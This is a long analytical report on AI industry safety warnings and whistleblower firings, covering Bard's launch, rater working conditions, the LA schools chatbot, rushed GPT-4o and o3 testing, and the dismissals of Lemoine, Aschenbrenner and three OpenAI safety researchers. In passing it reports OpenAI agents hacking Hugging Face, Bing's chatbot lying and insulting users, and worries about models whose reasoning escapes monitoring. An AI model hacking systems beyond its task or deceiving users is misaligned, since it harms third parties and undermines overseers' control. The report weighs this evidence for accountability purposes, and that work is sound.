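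Google gave its products readiness scores in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100 per cent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. An outsider can't easily judge whether that was reckless without knowing what the missing points stood for.

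One employee who tried Bard shortly before the launch called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had already asked colleagues in an internal message group not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

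Google could easily have checked these examples by asking Bard the same questions. They are weaker evidence of how much harm Bard would do, since hardly anyone learns to land a plane from a chatbot, although a holidaymaker might well ask one about diving.

In March, formal reviewers on Gennai's team also objected, concluding in a risk evaluation that Bard might do harm and was not yet ready for release. Bloomberg's sources say Gennai overruled them. She says that the decision was not hers alone, and that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

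On either account, Google heard the warning and launched Bard anyway. But if Gennai is right, the reviewers did get the leaders to attach conditions. Those conditions helped a good deal if the new guardrails stopped the answers about diving, and much less if Google mostly relied on disclaimers. Employees said the leaders thought the public would forgive the faults of anything called an "experiment". That may be true, but people could still be hurt by following bad diving advice.

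Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. At least three members of the responsible AI team had left in the January layoffs, but these affected about 12,000 people, so there is little reason to think that Google singled them out. Some employees believed that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Ethics staff, however, said they had instructions not to get in the way of new AI products. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, which would have given reviewers little power over release dates.

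### The raters who ran short of time

Google also used contract workers to judge Bard's answers. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, worked for Appen, an Australian company that supplied Google with raters. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, Stackhouse (2023) said he earned $14.50 an hour after ten years in the job. In May 2023 he wrote to Congress that the pace of the work would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He said raters often did not have enough time to evaluate longer answers.

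Some of the answers concerned serious matters. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's instructions for raters included an example discussing what evidence they could use to check the dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It added that the ratings "don't directly impact the output" of its models and that it had other ways of promoting accuracy.

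This reply is only partly reassuring. A single careless rating may well have no visible effect, but Google also said that it collected the ratings to improve its models. Many random mistakes cancel out in the average, but rushed raters tend to make the same mistake. Someone without time to check a fact will probably prefer the answer that sounds confident, so the average will favour confident answers whether or not they are true.

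Appen fired Stackhouse and five other raters about two weeks after he sent his letter. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, pointed out that the raters had spoken publicly about their working conditions, and filed charges against Google and Appen as joint employers. Appen later told the raters that they would be reinstated with back pay, according to another union press release. In September 2023 Stackhouse spoke in Washington as a working rater. The day he spoke, members of Congress wrote to nine AI companies about the treatment of such workers, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023), published by Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office.

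The timing and the quick reversal look suspicious. But the six had also spent nearly a year campaigning for better pay, so even if Appen wanted to punish them, the campaign may have been a bigger reason than what Stackhouse had written about Bard. Reinstatement isn't an admission of guilt either, because an employer may take workers back simply to end a dispute.

In January 2024 Google ended all its contracts with Appen. This was likely to hurt at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). Google described the decision as part of a wider review of its suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. Punishing six people who had already won their jobs back seems an unlikely reason to drop an entire supplier.

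The complaints about time continued at GlobalLogic, another supplier of raters, whose staff worked on Gemini. One rater who joined in early 2024 had 30 minutes for each task at first and 15 minutes six months later, according to a Guardian article quoted by the sociologist Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. In that time she had to read, check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Suppose the text makes ten factual claims, each of which takes two minutes to check, and reading it takes another two minutes. The whole task then takes

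2 + (10 × 2) = 22 minutes

which fits into half an hour. With 15 minutes, she can check only six of the ten claims. She said the tighter limit made her question the quality of her own work and the reliability of the AI.

GlobalLogic raters say the company banned them from using its internal social channels after the union gained members there. It later fired Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who had kept using the channels. He says he was fired days after he filed a whistleblower complaint, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Two other workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such cases, that they had unfairly lost their jobs over advocacy and openness about wages. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions. Alphabet had already denied being the employer when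 workers filed an earlier complaint about pay in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

These later cases seem to be mainly about pay and the right to discuss it. Stackhouse's case is ambiguous, but it is still stronger evidence that companies punish raters for warning about a chatbot.

### The Los Angeles schools' chatbot

On 20 March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed, a chatbot depicted as a smiling sun. AllHere, a Boston start-up, had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years. Ed used large amounts of student data, including academic results and special education accommodations, to answer questions such as what grade a child had in maths, according to LA School Report's *Whistleblower*.

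AllHere laid off Chris Whiteley, its senior director of software engineering, in April. He told district and state officials that the way Ed handled student records put them at risk of hacking and probably broke the district's own privacy rules, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported, citing The 74, the education news website that broke the story. His most specific complaint was that Ed included students' personally identifiable information in every prompt, even when it was irrelevant, according to Privacy International's *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*.

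A chatbot's software can add information to a user's question before passing it to the language model. If a pupil asks Ed nineteen questions about fractions and one about her grades, only the last requires her records, so a careful design would send them once. The design Whiteley described sends identifying details with all twenty questions, and each time is another chance for someone to intercept them or for a server to log them. The pupil wouldn't notice, because the answers about fractions could be equally good either way.

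In its defense, the district said that it had closely reviewed Ed for compliance with privacy law and its own policies, and that AllHere was contractually required to comply too, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). The district later added that AllHere was not allowed to store student data outside the United States without permission, LAist reported. Both statements describe the rules AllHere was supposed to follow, whereas Whiteley described what its software did. A sample of stored prompts would probably have quickly shown whether his description was accurate.

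The district's independent inspector general opened an inquiry, and investigators interviewed Whiteley by video, according to Keierleber (2024), in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*. By then the district had switched Ed off, but apparently not because of Whiteley. AllHere had furloughed most of its staff in June, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had left, according to Chapman (2024), in *Future of LAUSD’s AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch*. The company's chief technology officer stayed on with a very small team to keep Ed running.

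AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, and prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with fraud two months later. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of Alberto Carvalho, the district's superintendent, in connection with the AllHere contract. He spent his last months in the post on paid leave. He denied wrongdoing through his lawyers, and prosecutors had not charged him when Education Week (2026) reported on the case that June. He resigned on 21 June, according to *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI* (Butcher and Smith, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

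The scandal doesn't prove that Whiteley was right about everything, because a founder can commit fraud while her engineers handle data properly. Even a conviction would not show what Ed sent to its language model. Whiteley's layoff doesn't prove much either, because AllHere may simply have been running out of money. It furloughed most of the remaining staff about two months later.

Experts consulted by Education Week (2024) blamed the district as well as the supplier. They said the district had not clearly defined the problem Ed was meant to solve, had chosen an inexperienced company, and had set an overly ambitious timetable without proper protections for student data. If they are right, the district should have asked about the prompts before the March launch, and doing so would have prevented some of the problems Whiteley reported.

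### The GPT-4 trial in India

According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and used them for GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an American magazine investigation, which reported that Microsoft quietly tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. Its statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true if the review came after the trial had started.

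Users in India seem to have received disturbing replies from Bing's chatbot in November 2022, according to Fortune (2023). The following February, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Other users reported insults, lies and sulking. Microsoft limited the chatbot's responses, and people could hold long conversations with it again only after months of work.

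Lack of time was not really the problem, since the Indian trial appears to have exposed the fault about three months before Roose did. Either nobody at Microsoft took the complaints seriously or the company thought them too rare to matter. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft did not initially disclose the Indian trial or what it had learned from it. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Business Today (2023). OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for the warning, since the two companies were competitors as well as partners, but its advice turned out to be good.

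Altman had not told OpenAI's board of directors about the trial. He had also told them in late 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Another director, Tasha McCauley, gave a similar account in a deposition, although Courthouse News describes the three items as variants of ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian trial as one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023.

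McCauley's deposition came up in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with the company. But Musk's main complaint was that Altman and others had used a charity for their own profit, so the verdict does not decide whether Microsoft should have waited for the safety board.

### One week for GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4o. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could contribute to catastrophes such as a biological attack. Under the framework, testers rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI may release the model only if all the ratings are medium or below after it adds safeguards.

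OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. The company had sent out launch party invitations before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one person, who spoke to the Post anonymously for fear of retaliation. Fortune (2024), also citing people familiar with the situation, reported that the testing took nine days.

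A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, admitted that the schedule had been tight but said that a week was enough for the tests. He had expected the problem, and in April he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team also rehearsed the evaluations and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results.

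The fallback plan was sensible, because it allowed OpenAI to keep its date without releasing a model that had failed. It would not have helped with a danger that took longer than a week to find, or with results that the Safety Advisory Group had no time to understand. The invitations are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies have to plan events in advance and many of the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass. These employees objected mainly that OpenAI was treating its new safety rules as an afterthought.

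OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and it promised to allow more time in future. OpenAI also says that more than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o, and that it built evaluations from weaknesses they found in earlier versions. The single week was therefore only the last part of the testing, although it covered the finished model and the worst dangers. The public could not judge the results until OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, about three months after the launch.

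Nobody seems to have traced a catastrophe to GPT-4o. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the tests were adequate, but also with the possibility that the model was never capable of much harm of that kind and would have been safe without tests. The better argument for the employees is that OpenAI would need the same process for later, more capable models, and a team that has finished testing in a week may have to do so again.

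### How much time testers get now

A year later, testers apparently had only days to evaluate o3, a new reasoning model, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its release in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about the short deadlines, and that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources. If so, OpenAI did not keep its promise of more time for long.

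METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, made the same complaint from outside OpenAI. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR had "relatively little time" to test o3, less than it had for the earlier model o1. This complaint is more useful than another anonymous one because METR put its name to it.

The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline in testing, because testers may not work full-time throughout a long testing period. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations whom OpenAI invited to examine GPT-4, spent about ten hours testing it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). If each of GPT-4o's 70 outside experts had worked as long, the total would have been about 700 hours, or more than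 four months of full-time work for one person. A large team can do that much testing in a week, but a week doesn't also leave time to wait for corrections and test them.

Software has also taken over some of the work, so the number of days is a poorer guide to how much testing took place. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, for example, uses an AI grader and so requires far fewer hours of human reading. But people still have to decide what the grader should look for, read the strange cases and argue with colleagues about whether they matter. Testers say they had to rush these jobs.

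OpenAI publishes its safety framework and evaluations of its models, as TechCrunch noted in 2026. Scores are more informative if the company also reports how many hours people spent testing, which version they tested and when they received it. Regulators could also require a minimum testing period. But a company could obey such a rule by leaving a model untouched for a month, or avoid it by misdescribing the model. Devin Kim alleges that Jimmy Ba misdescribed a model at xAI to escape tests required by European law.

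## Firings for breach of confidentiality: Google in 2022, OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

METR could complain publicly about o3 because it is not part of OpenAI. An employee who tells outsiders the same thing may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Google fired Blake Lemoine in 2022 for disclosing product information. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in 2026, for allegedly leaking or mishandling information. All five had raised concerns about their employer's AI systems or its security, but both companies said those concerns were not the reason for the firings.

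### When checking a worry means sharing a secret

Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing household chemicals. Nobody on her team is a chemist, so she e-mails three transcripts to a friend who teaches chemistry. The e-mail is a sensible safety check, but it also gives an outsider unpublished material about her employer's product. If the company fires her for sending it, she can truthfully say that she lost her job for doing a safety check, even though the company has nothing against such checks.

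Companies have good reasons for confidentiality rules. Competitors could copy an unreleased design, criminals could exploit an unfixed weakness, and transcripts may contain users' private messages. An employee who is sure she is acting in the public interest may also misjudge what is safe to share.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by signing an agreement with an outside expert and telling staff in advance what they may discuss. But conversations tend to wander, and an employee who has permission to discuss one document often has to decide on the spot whether to answer questions about another. The rules may also cover which channels she uses, so she could break them by sending something harmless through the wrong app.

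### Telling a breach from a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason, true or false, that hides the real one. An employee may have broken a rule that her managers ignored until she criticised them, so proving the breach doesn't prove that the company fired her for it. Four kinds of evidence help show whether it did.

One is a written rule that existed before the employee acted and was clear enough to follow, such as a ban on showing outsiders unreleased code. A ban on sharing anything "sensitive" is much vaguer. Most people who work with outside experts will eventually break it, so managers can use it to fire almost anyone, including whoever annoys them.

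The company should also be able to say what information the employee is accused of sharing, with whom and when, so that she can respond, perhaps by showing that the information was already public or that her manager had approved sharing it. A company may reasonably withhold these details from the press, since disclosing them could repeat the leak, but that is no reason to withhold them from the employee, who has already seen the information.

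Equal treatment means that the company punishes people who did the same thing without criticising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 employees have used an unapproved messaging app and 10 of them are known critics. The company fires three people for using the app, and all three are critics. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of picking only critics would have been

10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 ≈ 0.012

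or about 1 in 80. That would be suspicious, though not conclusive, because the critics might have used the app to send more sensitive material than the others did.

Timing is the easiest evidence to find, but it is also the easiest to misread because the same events often lead to both warnings and leaks. If a company fires somebody a week after a warning, the warning may have been the cause, but a leak investigation may also have been under way that month. It helps to know whether the investigation began before the company knew who its critics were, and whether managers had tolerated the same conduct earlier.

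### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, to see whether it used discriminatory or hateful speech. The public could not use LaMDA at the time, but Google later based the first version of Bard on it.

During these tests LaMDA began to talk about its rights and personhood, and Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022 he sent executives a document making his case. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, whose team later reviewed Bard, looked into the claim and rejected it.

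Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. The Washington Post reported his story on 11 June, and he published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA the same day. Google fired him on 22 July. It said he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies, including the duty to protect product information. It also said it had put LaMDA through 11 reviews, found his claim wholly unfounded and spent months explaining this to him.

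Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google about sentience, mainly because LaMDA could have produced the same conversations without feeling anything. Such models learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings. Lemoine also steered the conversation. Near the beginning, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear, but that would explain its answers to him equally well.

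Some of LaMDA's answers could not have been true. It listed time with friends and family among the things that gave it joy, although it had no family. Such answers make its descriptions of its inner life poor evidence of sentience, but they don't prove that a chatbot could never be sentient, and philosophers disagree about whether one could.

Lemoine had originally been testing LaMDA for bias, but the publicity about sentience drew attention away from that work. He said that LaMDA reproduced stereotypes about racial and religious groups. Google does not seem to have answered his examples one by one. But in August 2022, a month after firing him, it let a small number of outsiders try LaMDA and warned them that the model could stereotype people by gender or cultural background.

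Of the five firings, Lemoine's is the easiest to justify as a response to a breach. Google cited data security policies, and he had published the transcript. He argued that he had merely shared a conversation he had had with a co-worker, but that defence works only if LaMDA was in fact a co-worker. The timing also favours Google, which had known about his claim for more than a month before it put him on leave, and fired him only after he had published.

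The leave is harder to judge. It began five days before he published the transcript and after he had contacted Congress, which looks more like whistleblowing than carelessness with a product. There is also too little public information to compare his treatment with that of other Google engineers who talked about unreleased products.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's two documents

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2024, OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. Silicon UK reported that the company also fired a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for the same reason after an internal investigation, and that it was not yet clear what either was supposed to have leaked.

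By his own account, Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo about security, not about what ChatGPT told its users. It argued that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its technical secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones. He shared the memo with the board of directors after a major security incident. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that human resources then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before firing him, the company allegedly questioned him at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty, and what he had done when the board briefly removed Altman.

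The alleged leak concerned a different document, brainstorming notes about safety that Aschenbrenner had shared with three outside researchers about six months before he was fired. He called the notes harmless. He says that when he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he thought the company had already made public. He also says he was told that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned.

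An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI did cite a specific disclosure, but it was weak grounds for firing him. The six-month gap also suggests that the notes weren't an urgent problem, unless the company had only just discovered them. The remark about the memo would be strong evidence of retaliation if it appeared in an e-mail or a recording, but the public has only his word for it. Izmailov's firing counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because he does not seem to have been known for a similar warning. It is impossible to say which account is right, because the rule that Aschenbrenner supposedly broke isn't public, and neither is OpenAI's treatment of other staff who asked outsiders for comments.

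### What Balesni, Korbak and Wang were worried about

The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak became OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

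They were concerned that new designs could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff can read those steps to understand why a model did something. A design that performs better but leaves less of its reasoning readable would tempt any company competing for customers, and if one company adopted it, the others might feel obliged to follow. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should keep their models' reasoning readable. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from several AI companies.

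According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal by August 2026 for AI companies to jointly agree to avoid such designs. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

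Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal, and METR had hired him to help examine the records of the Hugging Face attack. Some OpenAI staff were therefore supposed to discuss some secrets with him but not others, even though he was an outsider. Korbak communicated with him both on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

### The search for a leak

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

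Security officers called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The newspaper also reported that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, which gave the company a reason to worry about its secrets that had nothing to do with safety researchers.

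All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. After losing their jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that they had no reason to leak because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible but not conclusive. Someone else with the same worry might have thought publicity would help, and the argument doesn't rule out a careless remark to Greenblatt. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being the source.

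The deleted messages prevent investigators from checking what people said, so OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. How much depends on how many innocent people use the same setting. Suppose that, before looking at a phone, an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner is a leaker, and that 90 per cent of leakers delete their messages. If 60 per cent of innocent employees do so too, the chance that someone who deletes messages is a leaker is

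(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

or 14 per cent, hardly more than before. If only 10 per cent of innocent employees use the setting, the answer is 50 per cent. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, the setting reveals very little about who leaked.

### What OpenAI told each of them

The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

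| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail | She had permission at first, and later asked OpenAI to remove her access |

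Korbak described his firing in a post on 8 October, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He believes he was really fired for his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report.

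Wang's case is different because the alleged misconduct happened inside the company. She says an executive gave her access to their e-mail for recruiting, and that she asked OpenAI to remove the access nearly a year before she was fired. The company did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. In September 2026 she accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to end the access. She says she shared the contents with nobody.

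Much of this should be easy to check. An old request to the IT department would normally leave a record, and the mail system may have logged how often she opened the executive's messages. Her account would fit one accidental opening but not dozens. Oddly, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Perhaps OpenAI objected to something Wang did with the information, but it has not said what.

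### OpenAI's explanation

On 1 October OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 7 October a research executive wrote to staff that the company did not fire employees for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In the same memo, the executive strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter that the researchers posted publicly the next day.

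OpenAI gave its fullest statement on 9 October, writing that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It praised the three researchers for challenging ideas and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

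If OpenAI is right, the researchers' letter leaves out the worst of what they did. The three cannot easily disprove this, because OpenAI hasn't identified the additional breach publicly or, they say, to them privately. They mention a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not want a public back and forth. That is a reasonable policy towards the press, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the alleged breach.

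### Applying the tests to the three researchers

OpenAI says that its policies on handling sensitive information were clear, but it has not quoted the rule that each researcher broke. The spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not the sole reason for the firings and that the app was not approved, which does not necessarily mean that a written rule prohibited it. The three wrote in their letter that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. If so, the rule that Korbak is said to have broken may not have existed when he sent his messages. A dated copy of the policy would resolve much of this uncertainty.

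The company has not publicly identified the information either. It suspected the researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models, which are worth protecting. But suspicion does not establish that they leaked anything, and the reasons the researchers report concern how they communicated or whose e-mail they opened. In this respect the public knows less about their cases than about that of Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI pointed to a particular line.

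The evidence on whether OpenAI treated its employees equally is mixed. Wang was one of many who wanted to slow AI development, and 394 people at the company signed a July petition to that effect. OpenAI does not appear to have fired most of them, and Altman supported pacing in September, so the company probably did not fire Wang for this opinion alone. Its leaders also say they agree with the three about keeping models monitorable. But agreeing with a principle is easier than giving up a powerful design, and the three had been pressing for firm commitments. The investigators also questioned other employees. If any of them had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, it would matter whether they were less outspoken or had shared less.

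The firings came a month after The Information's article, which gave OpenAI an independent reason to investigate. They also came after a summer in which the three had argued for outside scrutiny. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property. The dates alone can't show whether the leak or this disagreement caused the firings.

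The public record does not show whether OpenAI had a good case against any of the three. The company fired them at the same hour and defended the decisions in a single statement, but it may have had a good case against one and not another. Wang might have a complete explanation for the e-mail while one of her colleagues had told Greenblatt too much, or the reverse.

### The response in Congress

After the first news of the firings, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", Common Dreams reported. He was already a critic of the industry and had proposed a law to pause the development of advanced AI.

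On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The answers would help with several of the tests above, particularly if OpenAI also provided the text of its policies.

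The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers, however, deny leaking anything confidential and say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. By their account, they were internal critics whom the company punished for authorised work. The label "whistleblowers" would better fit people who had deliberately passed secrets to METR to expose a danger, which the three deny doing.

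The letter also drew on a New York Times report about an earlier warning. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees allegedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned this when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. The two employees are not named, so nothing connects them with the three whom OpenAI fired.

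Casar asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. The company can decline to answer, because a letter from members of Congress is not a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case reaches discovery, it may reveal what staff told executives before the attack, though not necessarily why OpenAI fired anyone.

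One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, which would be a serious loss even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three firings. None of the three appears to have sued, and if they never do, OpenAI may never have to produce its investigation file in court.

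## How warnings reach the public, and what keeps them inside

How much a warning proves depends partly on how it became public. Balesni, Korbak and Wang gave their side in posts on X and an open letter, and OpenAI replied with short statements. Nobody was under oath, and each side could leave out facts that hurt its case.

### Anonymous leaks

Much of what the public knows about GPT-4o's week of testing and the dispute over ChatGPT's adult mode came from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. It found only six cases of named critics, some of which took years to unfold. The comparison is rough because AIWI selected these 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed.

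In a leak, the source decides what to reveal and the reporter decides what to print, and neither does so under oath. The company can deny the story or add context, but it can't question a source it can't identify. Readers usually don't learn what the source's job was, whether colleagues disagreed, or what the rest of a quoted document contains.

Having many sources makes up for some of this. According to AIWI, more than 30 current and former xAI annotators reported in September 2025 that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. That many people are unlikely to have invented the same thing, though it would help to know how many saw the material themselves. AIWI adds that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, while other AI companies filed 67,000. But the image generator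 that worried Devin Kim came out only in December 2024, which weakens the comparison.

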